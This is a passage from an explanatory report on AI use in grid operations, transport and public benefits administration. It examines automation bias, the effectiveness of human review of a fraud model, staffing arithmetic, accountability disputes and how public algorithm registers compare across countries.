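Grid operators already use machine learning for forecasts and advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes systems that give operators real-time information and recommendations. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is also funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

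Regulators have begun to examine the consequences. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports their view that wider use of AI to manage public utilities creates new risks. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing themselves to cyberattacks that they are still struggling to contain. They expect AI to displace workers and leave fewer chances for people to intervene, so they want safeguards now, before changes become too expensive. Their argument is reasonable because plant equipment can last for decades.

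People can easily blame AI for a failure without evidence. After outages at American banks and airlines in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said "I believe that it's the SI", according to *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The opinion article *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service* (McCoy, 2026) argues that the available evidence points to other causes. An operator could settle such a dispute about its own plant if its logs identified the AI's actions separately.

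McCoy is mainly concerned about losing staff who know how to restore a service. An experienced employee may have corrected a flaw in the written instructions for years without telling anyone. A company that automates from those instructions and then lets the employee go loses the correction. Before relying on manual control as a fallback, the water company should ask someone who did not write the instructions to run the pumps by following them.

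A better-documented failure, in transport, involved too much reliance on human help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals and disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. In some cases the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

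Such queues grow quickly. Ten people who each answer two requests a minute can handle 20 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, 300 are waiting after half an hour, and the next car waits 15 minutes. A test with one car, or on an ordinary day, would not reveal this delay.

Stopping is often sensible for a single self-driving car that is unsure what to do, but many stopped cars can block a city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze after an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, adds that some stopped robotaxis were blocking each other, so clearing the streets could require moving them in a particular order. Remote staff who help each car separately may not see that order. Operators of large fleets or networks should therefore test what happens when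 every unit requests help at once and nobody answers.

### When a person is too slow

A person can prevent harm only if the time needed to notice a problem, decide and act is shorter than the time until the harm occurs. Suppose that at a waterworks an alarm takes 5 seconds to appear, the operator takes 60 seconds to check a second gauge, and the pump takes 20 seconds to slow down. The total of 85 seconds is fast enough for a reservoir that will overflow in 40 minutes, but far too slow for a pressure surge that arrives in 4 seconds. The operator can approve the pumping schedule in advance, but automatic protection has to handle the surge because there is no time for a person to approve the response.

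The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time there can be. It was not an AI failure. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, the final collapse took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
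| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The voltage was too high, and each loss of generation pushed it higher. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand, and this human step contributed to the delay. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

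Automatic load shedding did operate, but it is designed to disconnect customers when there is too little generation. The problem here was high voltage, which shedding load can worsen because lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage. Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. When these generators disconnected because of the high voltage, they raised it further for those still connected.

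ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and says solutions are already available. Faster voltage control may not require AI, and an ordinary automatic switch is easier to test than a model that has learned when to connect a reactor. AI could still help earlier in the day by warning operators that the grid has little margin left, while they have time to act.

Automatic protection for an AI-controlled process must act before harm occurs, without waiting for the AI, a remote server or a person. It needs its own sensors, so that one false reading cannot affect both the AI and the protection. The AI must not be able to change the protection's limits. Engineers must test the protection against different kinds of failure, including the opposite of the failure they expect. If the same AI controller runs at many sites, they should also test whether all the sites would react to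 a disturbance in the same way at the same moment.

Above all, engineers have to choose the right safe state for each system. A chemical pump can usually stop, but a hospital's water supply should continue at its last safe setting. After the protection acts, operators need a clear message about what it did and enough time to take over.

The benefits agency can use the same method, with longer time limits. Its safe state is one in which rent payments continue. If the fraud model fails, or suddenly flags twice as many claims as usual, ordinary software stops passing its flags to officers, who return to the plain earnings rule until someone finds the cause.

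## Making human review effective

An officer reads every file that the benefits agency's fraud model flags. The agency relies on this review to keep its use of AI lawful and to protect honest claimants. The review works only if officers can tell wrong flags from right ones and act on what they find. Researchers have often tested people in this role, with mostly disappointing results, although some arrangements work better than others.

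### Trusting a system too much or too little

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, an officer follows a wrong output, for example by suspending a claim because of its high score even though the payslips explain the discrepancy. In an error of omission, the officer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as an employer that the file summary left out.

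The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. An officer who has just read twenty false alarms may dismiss the next file without opening it. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

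Calibrated reliance avoids both errors, and how often it leads officers to agree with the system depends on how often the system is right. By the agency's test figures, only 900 of the 5,850 flags each year are correct, so officers who made no mistakes would overrule about 85 per cent of the flags.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the system. The agency's score and file summary both draw on the claim form, so comparing them only checks one output against another. The original documents, the tax record and a telephone call to the claimant are better checks. Officers can also lose their independence by asking an outside chatbot for a second opinion. In *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 17 interviews about AI in British local government, participants described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes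 into such tools. One participant estimated that council traffic to ChatGPT had increased by over a thousand users a month.

The reviewer also needs time and competence, including knowledge of benefits law and the model's usual mistakes. That competence can fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the aid, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall, but the result is a good reason to have fraud officers investigate some claims without the model.

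Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system and must not be penalized for using it. If an officer can confirm a flag with one click but has to write a page and find a supervisor before dismissing it, the agency is discouraging dismissals regardless of its policy. A target for recovered money also discourages them.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers some of these needs. From December 2027, providers must design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stop it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or expressly protects an employee who often disagrees with the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people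 must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. At the agency, the software company can put a warning on the screen, but only the agency's managers can give officers enough time to heed it.

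Besides the *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries, British public law requires officials to actually exercise any legal discretion they hold, and generally forbids them to hand it to an outsider. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) concludes that unthinking reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these principles. An officer who always follows the score could therefore make a suspension unlawful even if the score was right.

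### Do people catch the errors?

Governments have relied on human oversight without much evidence that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion and seven required human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

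Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies assume. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In the United States, judges' freedom to overrule risk-assessment tools introduced a different bias. Judges often rejected the tools' advice, typically to jail people the tools had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

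Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when a technical fault caused their screening tool to display wrong risk scores for some reports of neglect or abuse. De-Arteaga and her co-authors found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could form their own view. This is encouraging for the benefits agency, provided its officers read the originals.

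Officials do not always trust a machine more than a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people). In the second, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction was attributed to the algorithm or the expert.

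The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Participants may still have weighed the evidence badly, because someone who trusts a bad algorithm as much as a bad expert would show no automation bias in this design.

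The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 Italians and Germans play applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then used the results to train a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and a "fair" one that did not.

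In 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The researchers told those with AI which type they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

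Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, whose recommendations favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Even when the AI strongly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its recommendations. They therefore ignored much of the useful advice but still adopted some of the AI's bias.

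This experiment suggests that telling staff about a system's bias is a weak safeguard by itself. But it may understate how well people can correct for bias, because participants earned money for choosing good performers and nothing for being fair. In later interviews, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the system. An agency that rewards staff for recovering money but says nothing about wrongful suspensions should expect similar behaviour.

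### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Its follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, and updates itself as new ones appear. Both report Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

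| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with a person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The 2026 figure for the second comparison is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The papers were all peer-reviewed, which takes time, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

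The relative skill of people and AI explains much of the pattern. In one experiment from the 2024 analysis, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, so people had overruled good advice too often. When classifying photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

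These experiments do not show that the benefits agency should remove its officers. In most of them, the person and the AI answered the same question from much the same information, whereas the agency's officers answer a different question from its model and can ask the claimant for more information. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start, too few for a firm result. The 2026 analysis had more data and found that dividing tasks this way was associated with better performance. Other features of the experiments may explain that association, but it supports keeping the officer's task separate from the model's.

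Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing their usual kind of work, whereas five of the nine used online workers, who had a reason to hurry and little stake in the result. Real officers have more at stake but may be just as hurried.

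### What helps

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for weaknesses, cites this finding from research on people and tries a similar method on the models. The agency's officers could first use the original documents to record what the claimant earned and declared, and whether anything explains the difference. The software would show the model's reasons only after they had done this. Officers may dislike this. Zerilli and colleagues warn that the more a design forces people to pay attention, the less satisfied they tend to be with it, so a staff satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between designs.

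Officers would still know that the model had flagged each file, because they would receive only flagged files. The agency can make them less sure by mixing in 1,000 randomly chosen claims a year. Reviewing these takes 500 hours at half an hour each, but the agency needs a random sample anyway to learn how much fraud the model misses.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is much easier than solving the problem alone. This could plausibly explain the conflicting results. For example, an officer can take a minute to check "The claimant declared €1,100 for March and the tax office has €1,450"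 against a payslip, whereas "Unusual earnings pattern" gives them nothing to check.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake when they had a favourable attitude to AI or when correcting it took extra work. The agency should therefore use the same short form for confirming and dismissing a flag.

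People find it particularly hard to check a model that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which judges knew that a model was correct most of the time. In one, none of the aids helped overall, although arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the other, participants who researched a question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was false. An officer who looks only for evidence of fraud could make the same mistake. The form should therefore ask for the best innocent explanation of a discrepancy as well as the evidence against the claimant.

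Zerilli and colleagues also mention emerging evidence, from simulated trials, that warning judges about a risk tool's low accuracy can reduce over-reliance. The agency could usefully warn its officers that 11 out of 13 flags are wrong. The advice on dividing work between people and machines is harder to adopt, because Zerilli and colleagues want organisations to bar people from interfering with a machine's output where the machine is clearly better, while Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard that output. The agency can follow both by leaving the arithmetic on earnings to software and letting an officer close any file regardless of the result.

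### The hours that review takes

Reviewing 5,850 flags at 30 minutes each takes 2,925 hours a year. If an officer can spend 1,500 hours a year reading files, the agency needs two officers for this work alone. This estimate is probably too low because the test figures suggest that about 2,556 of the flags concern tenants with irregular earnings, whose files contain more payslips and employers. If these take an hour each, the total rises to 4,203 hours.

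Suppose the agency can afford only one officer. Keeping every flag would leave about 15 minutes for each. The agency could instead raise the model's threshold to the "high" setting from the test, which would produce 1,690 flags and require 845 hours at the full half-hour each. The model would miss more fraud, but the officer would read the remaining files properly. Managers often treat the threshold and staffing as separate decisions, although fixing one determines what the other has to be.

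Even careful review leaves many errors. If officers overturn 60 per cent of the 4,950 false flags, they clear 2,970 honest claimants and leave 1,980 wrongly flagged. Suppose they also mistakenly clear 10 per cent of the 900 real frauds. Of the 2,790 claims still flagged, 810 are fraudulent, so precision rises from 15 to 29 per cent, but most of the people still under suspicion are innocent.

The agency already requires a second officer to approve any suspension. If that officer also caught 60 per cent of the remaining errors, independently of the first, the number of honest claimants still under suspicion would fall from 1,980 to 792. If the second officer merely countersigned, the number would not change, and each officer might assume that the other had read the file. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, found a similar risk when they mapped the oversight of an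 AI hiring system, where two people shared the role and it was possible that neither would take responsibility. The second officer should therefore read the documents before seeing the first one's conclusion.

### Measuring the reviewers

The share of flags that officers overrule is easy to misread. The hypothetical teams below all review the same 5,850 flags.

| Team | Overrule rate | Honest claimants still flagged | Frauds wrongly cleared |
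|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0% | 4,950 | 0 |
| Cautious | 52% | 1,980 | 90 |
| Quick to overrule | 82% | 495 | 360 |
| Closes files at random | 85% | 762 | 762 |
| Makes no mistakes | 85% | 0 | 0 |

A rate near zero is a clear warning when most flags are wrong, but a high rate is little evidence of effective review, because the random team has the same rate as the perfect one.

Gaube and colleagues treat the search for an AI's errors as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for evidence and acts once there seems to be enough. The standard model of such tasks has separate measures for how well people distinguish right flags from wrong ones and how much evidence they want before acting. Under that model, the cautious and quick teams distinguish flags equally well, but the quick team needs less evidence to overrule one. Training would not turn one team into the other,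 but an instruction about how strong the evidence of fraud must be could. Moving from the cautious standard to the quick one would clear 1,485 more honest claimants and miss 270 more frauds, or 5.5 more honest claimants cleared for each additional fraud missed.

To find out which team it has, the agency can plant files whose correct outcome it already knows. Airports do something similar by showing security staff scanner images of real bags with fictitious weapons added. Testers would take old claims that officers had investigated thoroughly, change the names and put them in the queue as new flags. Some of the planted flags must be correct, or an officer who dismissed everything would get a perfect score. The software must also block any letter or suspension on these files, so that no real person is affected.

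A small number of planted files gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If a team catches 30 of 50 wrong flags, its true rate probably lies between 46 and 72 per cent. For a single officer who catches six of ten, the range is 31 to 83 per cent, which is too wide to judge that officer's work. Planted files also contain only errors that the testers thought of, and officers may recognise them and take extra care. The agency should therefore also give a random sample of real reviewed files to an experienced colleague who doesn't know the original outcome.

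Planted files can also reveal discrimination. Testers can prepare two versions of the same file that differ only in the claimant's name and compare how often officers dismiss the flag. This check is important because participants in the Joint Research Centre's study overruled even the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

The time officers spend on each case can reveal reviews that were too short to be meaningful. Nobody can read a tenant's payslips, letters and tax record in 90 seconds. Managers need to see the full range of times, because an average of 30 minutes may conceal a team that spends 58 minutes on half its files and two minutes on the rest. A short review can be legitimate, for instance when one letter settles the matter, and a long time may only mean that the officer left the file open during lunch. If managers turn review time into a target, officers will leave files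 open to meet it. Logs of which documents an officer opened are harder to fake, though they can't show whether the officer understood them.

### Humanwashing and who takes the blame

A weak review can be worse than none if it makes a faulty system look safe. Green argues that oversight policies give agencies a false sense of security and let them and their suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an employee who is held responsible in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

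Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accuse researchers, companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use green advertising. The phrase suggests safety without stating what the person sees, when they can step in or whether their involvement makes any difference. Laws that apply only to fully automated decisions encourage this, because an organisation can avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence there is of that effect.

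That is a good test, but they overstate part of their case. They infer from the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. In that analysis, when the AI was stronger than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone but much better than the person alone, with a gain of 0.74. This is evidence against using a person to correct a superior system on the same task, but it doesn't show that decisions get worse as models improve.

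The dispute over a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how hard it is to assign responsibility without a public account of the human review. In the war that began on 28 February 2026, the AI-enabled Maven system, made by the US company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude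 had played, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one about every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, so neither this figure nor Amodei's statement that a human decides shows how long anyone spent checking the school.

Gaube and colleagues, 20 researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, accept much of the criticism of human oversight. They warn that oversight can become symbolic and that overseers can become scapegoats. They define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. To meet this definition, an organisation has to do more than employ a reviewer. It has to assign the role deliberately and make sure that overseers can get, notice, interpret and act on the relevant information.

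They also spread the work over several layers. One person checks individual outputs, another looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed, and a third enforces the rules. In a paper on automated decisions, the EU's data-protection supervisor similarly considers human judgement at several stages, including a system's design (EDPS, 2025). At the agency, a fraud officer might see nothing odd in one flagged seasonal worker, while an analyst would notice that seasonal workers account for nearly half of the false flags.

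The framework is more useful for planning oversight than for proving that it works. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and it revealed gaps in responsibility. They did not test whether organisations that use it make fewer harmful decisions, and they acknowledge that there is no settled way to check whether oversight meets the legal requirements. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, then obtain public approval before using the algorithm. The planted files and timed reviews would give the benefits agency some of that evidence during its trial on old claims, when it can still stop the project if the results are poor.

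The agency can also decide in advance who is responsible for what. The officer is responsible for reading the evidence and giving honest reasons. The head of the fraud team is responsible for how much time officers get for each file and for protecting officers who overrule the model. The data manager is responsible for the model's error rates, and the senior official who approved the system is responsible for its continued use. If a tenant loses their home after an officer had to review 40 files in a day, the investigation should start with the person who set that workload.

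## Public registers and public trust

Even if the benefits agency's officers review its flags carefully, claimants cannot watch them do it, so they have to decide whether to believe the agency. Andrews defines trust as a willingness to believe that an organisation acts in good faith and with integrity, and meets people's expectations. Trustworthiness is the extent to which an organisation or system merits that trust. An advertising campaign can raise trust, but only lower error rates, better reviews and quicker corrections make the agency more trustworthy.

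Raising trust alone does harm, because people who believe that a system is accurate are less likely to challenge it. Suppose 792 honest claimants are still under suspicion after two officers have read their files, and anyone who objects gets their payments back. If 30 per cent object, 238 claimants get their payments back, but only 119 do if a reassuring campaign halves that share. The agency also receives half as many complaints, which its managers may take as proof that the system has improved.

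Too little trust is also harmful, because people entitled to rent support may not claim it if they fear a false accusation. Claimants' trust, like officers' reliance on the model, should match how well the system works.

### What surveys and experiments have found

More people use AI than trust it. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. YouGov polled 1,287 American adults in December 2025 and concluded that trust had not grown with use, especially where personal data, money or health were involved. A benefits claim can involve all three. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar gap in a survey from July 2026, although its participants came from an online panel, not a random sample.

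Behaviour is a poor measure of trust. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it, so people may depend on a tool they say they distrust. Use of a government service is an even weaker measure because, as Andrews points out, people can choose between technology companies but not between governments. A tenant who needs rent support will fill in the form whatever they think of the software behind it.

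The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain, and 72 per cent said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI (cited in Mackenzie-Gray Scott). BCG, a consultancy that advises governments, is more optimistic about public opinion in *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity* (2026). It concludes that trust rises when people can ask for human review and see performance reports and independent audits. About 30 per cent of its respondents worried about the accuracy of AI-generated decisions, slightly fewer than worried about jobs.

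In one preregistered experiment, participants read short descriptions of public services run by people or with AI. Descriptions of efficiency gains in routine tasks raised trust in government but made participants feel less in control. When the descriptions stressed that AI decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell. An agency that advertises only faster decisions may therefore gain trust but lose it once claimants learn how hard those decisions are to challenge.

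Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how trust is affected by explaining an algorithm's decision and by making the algorithm available for inspection, using the cases of a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explanation increased trust more, though the effects differed between the two cases. Publishing a system's details is therefore unlikely to gain many claimants' trust by itself.

News of one algorithm's failure can make people distrust other algorithms. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023) found that people generalised from one government algorithm's mistake to other algorithms more than from one official's mistake to other officials. They saw algorithms as more similar to one another than people are. People may therefore distrust the benefits agency because of Robodebt or the Dutch childcare scandal, even though it had no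 part in either.

Some features that raise trust can be faked. The promise of a human decision-maker reassures people, but a reviewer who approves everything the system flags corrects none of its errors. Consultation carries a similar risk. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) describes a public panel that the innovation charity Nesta ran on Magic Notes, an AI tool for social workers. Only 13 per cent of participants were satisfied with how social care currently worked, and after discussion 74 per cent thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. This is useful evidence of informed opinion. The director of the Nesta team also recommends the process as a way to build confidence, but a panel makes a system more trustworthy only if it can change or stop the project.

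### What a useful register entry contains

A public register is a website on which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in 2020. Most claimants will probably never read a register, but journalists, campaigners, lawyers and auditors can use it to find faults that no single claimant would notice.

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews the research on whether public registers work. Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups told the researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use to them. Only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment. Filling in the entries did make officials think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was, which Nieuwenhuizen calls a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Other critics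 warn of "ethics theater", in which the existence of a register gives a false impression of oversight.

A useful register entry describes the whole decision process, because a list of algorithms would omit much of what harms people. The register's definition of AI also affects which systems it covers. According to Peljto and colleagues, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the AI Act give logistic regression, a common method for scoring risk, as an example of a method that is not AI. A register that followed those guidelines could leave out a simple fraud score.

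The entry also needs to distinguish the data used to train a model from the data the model uses for each case. The standard of Eurocities, a network of European cities, has separate fields for the two, whereas the Dutch national standard has no field for training data. A fraud model may use only harmless-looking facts about a claim and still have been trained on investigations that singled out migrants. Britain's records have two levels. The first is a plain summary for the public, and Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes the second as detailed information for experts.

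Registers most often leave out the information that would help someone challenge a system. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register it analysed gave the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the American register had a field for how to appeal, and only the Dutch and American registers had fields for risks. The French and Dutch registers had fields for the legal basis, and the French and American registers had fields for outside evaluation.

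Asking agencies for more information does not guarantee that they will provide it. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 types of information that Das and Guha looked for, but on average agencies completed only 54.9 per cent of those 21. Argentina's inventory had five types, all complete. The average American entry therefore still contained more information, with about 11 or 12 completed fields, but readers could not tell whether a blank meant that a safeguard was missing or that nobody had recorded it. Peljto and colleagues report that one remedy is to make organisations justify each missing answer.

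### How five registers compare

The counts below come from data that Das and Guha collected in the summer of 2026. Like other counts of AI uses, these do not show which government relies on AI most.

| Register | Entries | Who must publish | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency records | 133 | Central departments and many public-facing agencies, as a matter of policy | Councils and police forces have no duty; exemptions include national security |
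| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,507 | Nobody, as registration is voluntary | Some cities have published nothing, and some entries lack an impact assessment |
| US federal inventory | 3,611 | Federal agencies | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies are exempt, and many fields are blank |
| French inventory | 120 | Public bodies, by law, except small ones | Few entries for a duty that dates from 2016 |
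| EU high-risk database | No comparable count yet | Providers and public deployers of high-risk systems | Police, migration and border systems go into a closed section |

To judge compliance, an outsider needs to know how many systems ought to be in the register, and the British government doesn't have that figure. *Government Departments*, a minister's answer to Parliament, says that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use (Murray, 2026). The duty to publish comes from policy rather than law, and the government enforces it by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before they get money for a tool. A tool that needs no new money could escape this check. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools they had identified by March that year. This is progress, but the target left out any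 tool they failed to identify.

Independent lists show how much an official register can miss. Das and Guha compared the British records with 135 British entries in an EU-wide catalogue and could confirm only six matches. The two lists have different scopes, and some matches were probably too hard to recognise, so the missing entries are not all breaches. The charity Public Law Project keeps its own register of automated tools in British government. Stuart reports in *Updated PLP resource on government’s use of automatic decision making* that the register had 55 tools in August 2024 and rated 38 as having low transparency and only one as high.

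In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, of which 5 per cent (about 22) were in the public register. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that 167 of the systems were still experimental and that not every system had to be registered. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), the court's spokesman, Ewout Irrgang, saw a "drive not to classify AI systems as risky" because a lower risk class brings fewer duties. In July 2025 the data-protection authority called for compulsory registration after finding that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025)).

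The Dutch register has since grown quickly. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, 40 per cent more than in July 2025. Amsterdam had published 69, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any. The descriptions also vary in quality. One municipality classed its online civil affairs system as "impactful" but left the impact-assessment field blank, although the system was still in development.

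The American inventory is larger because federal agencies must report, but agencies control what outsiders see. The Justice Department calls its own list incomplete and withholds some information under existing laws and policies, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Brookings reports that the inventory omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in 2025. Some uses also lack a permanent identification number, so readers cannot track them from year to year or see which have disappeared. OMB does require a separate entry for every high-impact use, even of an ordinary commercial product.

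France has the broadest legal duty of these countries. Agerbak of the Public Law Project explains that it covers tools that only assist a decision as well as those that make it. The small number of entries suggests that a legal duty achieves little if nobody enforces it. Australia has had a similar experience with the short AI transparency statements that became compulsory for federal bodies in February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to locate or gave readers little information.

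The EU database has no compliance record yet, because the AI Act's main high-risk duties start in December 2027. Infrastructure operators will register their high-risk systems with national authorities rather than in the EU database, so people may not be able to find out there whether AI helps run their local water supply.

### Does publication help cheats?

Officials often refuse to describe fraud models because, they say, fraudsters would learn to evade them. This objection has some force, since a claimant who knew that a long tenancy lowered the score could invent one, and an attacker who knew the exact version of the software could look up its weaknesses. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used this argument when it released redacted data-protection assessments of its AI. Winson reports in *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP* that the Information Commissioner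 accepted the argument and the requester appealed to a tribunal.

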